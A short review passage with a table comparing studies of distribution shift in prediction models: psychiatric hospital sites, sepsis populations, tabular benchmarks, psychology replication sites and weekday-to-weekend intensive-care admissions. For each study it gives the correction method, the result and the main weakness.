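Deployment labels existed in all of these studies, which is how the researchers could see whether a method had worked.

| Study | Shift | Use of deployment labels | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Between four psychiatric hospital sites | Scoring only | Inverse-odds weights from logistic regression | Almost no substantial improvement in scores at other hospitals | No reported balance checks or effective sample sizes, and weak predictors |
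| Gao and colleagues, in the review by Ploddi and colleagues | Between populations of hospital patients at risk of sepsis | Scoring only | Weights from penalised logistic regression or a random forest | Better ranking of patients, but mixed Brier scores | A single application |
| Liu and colleagues | Natural shifts in tabular data, with accuracy falling by more than 8 points | Splitting the fall into its causes | Decomposition of the fall in accuracy | Changed p(y\|x) the main cause in 80% to 87% of 169 pairs | Only large falls counted |
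| Jin and colleagues | Between 65 sites repeating psychology experiments | Checking the intervals, and setting limits from other hypotheses | Entropy balancing and doubly robust adjustment, then intervals scaled by the covariate shift | Adjustment alone fell short of 95% coverage; scaled intervals mostly reached it | Treatment effects only, and no protection when the recorded inputs stay the same |
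| Jeanselme and colleagues | From weekday to weekend admissions in intensive care | Scoring, and training the weekend model for comparison | Joint model of survival and test ordering, with no deployment data in training | Seven-day transfer loss of 0.014, against 0.032 when ignoring test ordering | One hospital, wide uncertainty and no weighted model for comparison |
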